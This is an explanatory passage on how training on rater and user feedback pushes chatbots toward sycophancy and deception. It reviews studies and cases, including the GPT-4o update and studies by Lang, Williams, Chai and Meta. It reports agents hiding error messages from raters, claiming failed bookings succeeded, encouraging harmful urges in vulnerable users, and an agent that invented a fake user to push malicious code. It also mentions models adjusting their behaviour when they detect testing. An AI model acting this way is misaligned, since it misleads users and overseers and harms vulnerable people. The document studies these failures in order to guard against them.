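They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that could read the whole story, and a reward model that could read it too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement.

The rerun doesn't isolate the cause, because the critics also changed the underlying model and had it reason before answering. When they kept those changes and brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So part of the original pattern depended on the older model or the way it answered. They didn't repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming task, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions short.

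Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either. This is true of many rating jobs, but their paper hadn't mentioned it, and their own evaluators did have the story. The human results are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained by a grader that can't check facts. They are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a competent developer would at least show the reward model the document. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They point out that deployed products trained on users' own feedback have misled users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known example.

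### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often can't see everything they are judging, and a grader who can't see the story is an extreme case. A user who rates ChatGPT's summary of some web pages usually hasn't read the pages, and a programmer who approves an AI agent's work has rarely read every command it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what a system did. The raters in their analysis value the right things and reason sensibly from what they can see.

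In one of their examples, an agent has to install some software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, because then nobody knows there is something to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid one, an empty log looks worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. That is better than the −1 for a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. If the rater thought the chance was above one in three, an empty log would look worse than a visible error, and training would no longer reward hiding errors.

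But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose another program prints nothing when it installs correctly. A quiet success is worth 3, and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 2. A rater who thinks silence means success only half the time values silence at 1.5, so the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would do, and leaves the adviser no time to discuss what comes next.

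They call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define both by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy leads the rater to overestimate its results by more, on average, and looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy leads the rater to underestimate its results by less, but achieves less.

Their main theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed rule for what the rater sees in each situation. Under these assumptions, if RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two failures. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

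A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hides errors, and reasoned perfectly, would judge its work correctly on average. But that rate changes during training, so a rater who starts with the right amount of trust can be misjudging the work a week later.

A developer could instead build the rater's beliefs into the formula, and treat a good rating of an empty log as a judgement about what probably happened. This approach found the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the three was luck. However, the developer has to know what raters believe about work they can't see, and sometimes even perfect knowledge of those beliefs isn't enough. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. The developer therefore can't learn from ratings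 how bad it is to turn them off in that case, and an agent might learn that it is harmless.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters can judge better if they wait to see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice straight away is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. For example, a shopping chatbot can raise its ratings by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution.

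Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers simulate them. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a second step works out whether the product meets the customer's needs. The rater gives a score only after both steps. The simulation of what happens after the purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't make a purchase turn out better by praising the product.

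The raters in training were also simulated, by the model Llama-3.1-70B. When the small chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, their satisfaction scores rose steadily while the true value of their advice fell. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant had a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots about three products and decided whether to buy a product. Participants rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price; buying nothing scored 0; and an unsuitable purchase scored −1.

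| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who evaluates chatbots by asking users. People were about equally happy with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, although one chatbot had left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

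The shopping task suits the method unusually well, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Simulating the effects of a reply about self-harm would mean covering months and relying on contested assumptions. The chatbot can't change the simulator's ratings with false claims, but if the simulator is flawed, the chatbot could learn to recommend products that are wrongly rated as good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

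### Better graders and automatic checks

If raters' choices are biased, a larger reward model may only copy the bias more accurately. Shapira and colleagues found that three reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts. All three are small by 2026 standards, so this doesn't rule out an improvement at larger sizes. In the reading task, accuracy jumped after the critics let both models see the story, which suggests that what a grader can see may matter more than its size.

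Automatic checks don't depend on raters' tastes. If a computer can run a program or verify a proof, a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. But a check can be too narrow. In the study by Wen and colleagues, an automatic check rewarded the model's programs for passing the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write code that passed easy tests. A developer can add harder tests for code, but no automatic test exists for an answer about grief or a business plan.

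### From rater error to loss of control

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned in November 2026 that training for high scores could end in disaster. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the estimate for the coming year. According to Field, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix because it gives a system an incentive to score well instead of teaching it to help people.

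The argument from rater error to loss of control has roughly four steps:

1. Raters make mistakes that favour certain kinds of answer.
2. Training makes those kinds of answer more common.
3. As systems become more capable, raters can check less of their work, so training rewards appearances more.
4. A capable system trained this way comes to pursue high scores for their own sake, and works around the people who stand in its way.

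The evidence for the first two steps is good, and Lang and colleagues' analysis makes the third plausible. A critic will mostly attack the fourth. The mathematics of amplification describes a shift in the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. A chatbot can agree with a mistaken user 88% of the time without any goal that lasts beyond the conversation, let alone a plan to stay in power. If anything, a system trained to please people might be quick to stop when asked.

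Christiano's main example doesn't fill this gap. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project, then invented a supportive user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. This fits the claim that systems will deceive people to complete a task, but the maintainer was an obstacle, not a rater. The agent may have learned to push past obstacles by training on tasks that were checked automatically, in which case more accurate raters would not have prevented the deception. The incident is better evidence for the general worry about training for high scores than for the specific claim that training exploits raters' mistakes.

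Developers can correct only the faults that people notice. OpenAI now has contractors mark down flattery, but a rater who never learns about the hidden error messages will never mark them down. Tools that look inside the model may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that, according to Christiano, systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. A developer could then see good behaviour in every test and still not know how the system behaves elsewhere.

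Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano expects better graders and fixes for exploited rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also puts the chance of a system able to overthrow a government within a year at one in three, unless development slows down. That estimate depends mainly on how fast AI improves, so no experiment on raters could produce it. Someone could accept all the research on biased ratings and still think the forecast far too high, or could share Christiano's alarm but expect the danger to come from another part of training.

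## Chatbots trained on users' approval and engagement

In the best-known case of a chatbot learning to please its raters, the raters were ordinary users, not paid workers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

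### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Each update combines many small changes that staff have tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

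Changes that look harmless separately can make a chatbot more flattering when combined. Suppose the existing reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one. The thumbs signal then adds 0.3 points to the flattering answer, and a change to memory adds another 0.3. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1 points, so training makes flattery more common.

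OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term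 feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI has confirmed that it added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic. The claim that the signal caused the increase is an inference. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions would test the claim directly, but OpenAI did not report such a test in either statement.

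The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI used a new prompt to limit the damage, which suggests that instructions could reduce the sycophancy but doesn't show that the old instructions had caused it.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's notes, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement in OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have liked these versions for other good reasons, such as clearer writing, but their approval was not evidence of better reasoning.

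The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). If so, OpenAI counted return visits in the model's favour, though they may partly have reflected the problem.

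The April update can't account for all the harm that people have linked to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the Times investigation reprinted in The Star, describes strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, a month before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises were or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

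### The lawsuits

One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the case was going before a jury. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. They claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Remember who did what"), which cites the Associated Press. GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT in May 2024, so this claim concerns a release eleven months before the April 2025 update.

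In October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. The suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

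These are allegations. Even if a court finds that ChatGPT harmed someone, that won't by itself show that training on users' feedback caused the harm, because a chatbot can also pick up agreeable habits from the text it was first trained on or from paid raters.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Researchers can isolate the effect of user feedback by training a chatbot on nothing else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

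1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

The researchers built four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour. They derived the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ratings because language models were very bad at pressing a button only occasionally, as people do.

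| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as theft or drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | A pleasant experience after choosing the risk | To leave out the dangers so that the user would choose it |
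| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, the chatbot could win over every user by harmful means. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy experiment so that most users rewarded good advice and only a minority were vulnerable. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and vulnerable users had traits such as being gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly.

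The chatbot could also target vulnerable users through less obvious clues than gullibility. In another test, half the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the people who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages contained no clue, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

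Contractors are harder to target in this way because a chatbot usually has no information about the contractor who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user, by contrast, reveals a great deal in conversation and then supplies the reward.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training examples, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests had already failed to detect most of the problem. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, because the test questions didn't come from people with the traits that marked users as vulnerable.

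They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to dissuade users, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter let much of this through, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the failed booking.

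Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can't show

The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users. It can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, since the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. They also made every booking fail, and gave users who took a harmful risk a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unrealistic, and say that testing such chatbots on real people would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

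The method of assigning thumbs may also have made a small minority unusually influential. The published algorithm picks the best-rated 6.25% of all conversations. If the vulnerable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples (2 ÷ 6.25). With a real button, their influence would depend on how often they pressed it compared with everyone else. Few people press such buttons, so a minority that presses them often could still have a large effect.

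### Chai: rewarding longer conversations

The company Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict how Chai's users would react to a reply. The chatbot was a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned on novels. They used the reward models to pick the best of four replies it generated, and didn't retrain the chatbot.

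The researchers tried several signs of a good reply, including whether the user kept chatting and whether they accepted the reply without pressing a button for another. They then gave groups of new users chatbots with different reward models for 30 days, and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
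|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Asking for another reply is a fairly clear complaint about the first one, but people may keep chatting out of habit or to correct a mistake. The difference between 12% and 25% is about twice its stated uncertainty, so it is probably real. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. Those with very long conversations had fewer of them, though this correlation doesn't show that long conversations caused people to return less often.

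In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. A system trained on conversation length can therefore pick up effects unrelated to what the chatbot wrote.

The retention figures are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% increase means 13. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra users were better off. Someone may return to an artificial friend because it is good company or because they have come to depend on it, and retention figures don't show which.

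Chai had a commercial interest in the result, and its researchers treated engagement and entertainment as the main goal for a social chatbot. Their paper still contains placeholders where some numbers should be, so its smaller findings should be treated with caution. They also published users' conversations after removing identifying details, though users who confided in an artificial friend may not have expected that.

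### Meta: rewarding hearts

Meta trained on approval instead of conversation length. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply will get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts users had given.

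They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
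| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

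Chai's signal therefore pushed its chatbots towards keeping people talking, while Meta's pushed towards a warm farewell. Training on engagement and training on approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour in different ways, and a developer who guards against one distortion may miss the other.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no fixed zero. The gap of 0.25 points is easier to interpret, and implies that raters would prefer the original model's answer to that of the version trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it does not quite fit the claim in the paper's summary that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety.

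Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the heart rate was associated with 8% higher odds of still using it. But the strongest training raised the rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. If the rate means hearts per message and the link is causal, that increase would raise the odds by about 0.02%. All the researchers worked for Meta, which benefits when people return, and they report no measure of whether users were better off.

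### For and against learning from users

Users often know things that contractors have to guess. A person who asked for a recipe knows which ingredients are in the kitchen and whether the meal turned out well. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. User feedback also costs almost nothing to collect. Even at Meta's low rate, a billion replies would receive a million hearts. If users have no influence, the company's staff and contractors decide how the chatbot behaves towards everyone.

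Training on feedback buttons gives the most influence to the people who press them most often. A heart is decent evidence about an answer's tone but weak evidence about its truth, because most people rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Dependence is harder to correct because it can be profitable. A company that pays contractors to catch factual errors has good reason to want accurate ratings, but one that trains its chatbot on return visits may earn more from users who rely on it too much. Such a company won't see the problem in its sales figures.

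User feedback is most useful where people can check the result and would soon notice a failure, as when a programmer runs code. It is least reliable when someone is lonely, in crisis or seeking support for a mistaken belief. Meta's largest gains came in companionship and relationship support, where a heart reaction is weak evidence of whether the conversation helped the person. A developer could exclude heart and thumb reactions in such conversations from the reward and still learn from those in other conversations.

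### Limiting what users' signals can do

The simplest safeguard is to give the user-feedback reward a low weight. In Meta's experiment, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the extra hearts with less than a third of the loss in helpfulness, and without the repeated goodbyes. But a weight that is safe for most users may not be safe for all. For example, the other rewards might put a flattering answer 0.5 points behind an honest one, while the reward model for user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. A weight of 0.1 adds only 0.2 points, so the honest answer still scores higher overall. For a user whose messages suggest an unusually strong desire for praise, the same model might score the flattering answer 8 points higher. The same weight then adds 0.8 points, which puts the flattering answer ahead.

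A developer could instead cap how much users' signals can add to any one answer's reward. With a cap of 0.4 points, flattery would lose in both cases if the other rewards do put it 0.5 points behind. Han and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which hearts count only if an answer already scores well for helpfulness. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They haven't tested it, and the booking experiment shows a likely weakness, which is that a chatbot can learn whatever the helpfulness score fails to penalise.

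Developers also need to test specifically for sycophancy, because OpenAI's tests before the April launch didn't measure it. Contractors who mark down flattery can help, but a few standard questions won't reveal a chatbot that flatters only certain people. A better test would send the same request with profiles of different users, including lonely, gullible and extremely confident people, and compare the answers. Developers should also inspect real conversations that earned unusually high approval, since those affect training most.

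Small trials with users are poor at detecting rare harm. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people would include about one such person, and the average rating would hardly move. At the same rate, the update would seriously harm 50,000 people among 500 million users. This is a good reason to let expert testers block a launch even when the trial looks good, as OpenAI has promised to do.

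Measuring long-term benefit is harder. Han and colleagues propose future training on retention, engagement and trust, but a chatbot that made people dependent could score well on all three. Developers could learn more by asking people weeks later whether the advice worked, or whether they wish they had spent less time with the chatbot. Even these answers could be biased, because people who quit may not reply and deluded people may be very happy with the chatbot.

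Such measurements also take time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a three-month study of one version would often end after the next had replaced it. A developer could avoid this problem by training two versions of every update, one with users' signals and one without, and always giving the same randomly chosen people the version trained without them. That would cost more, but it would measure the effect of the signals themselves.
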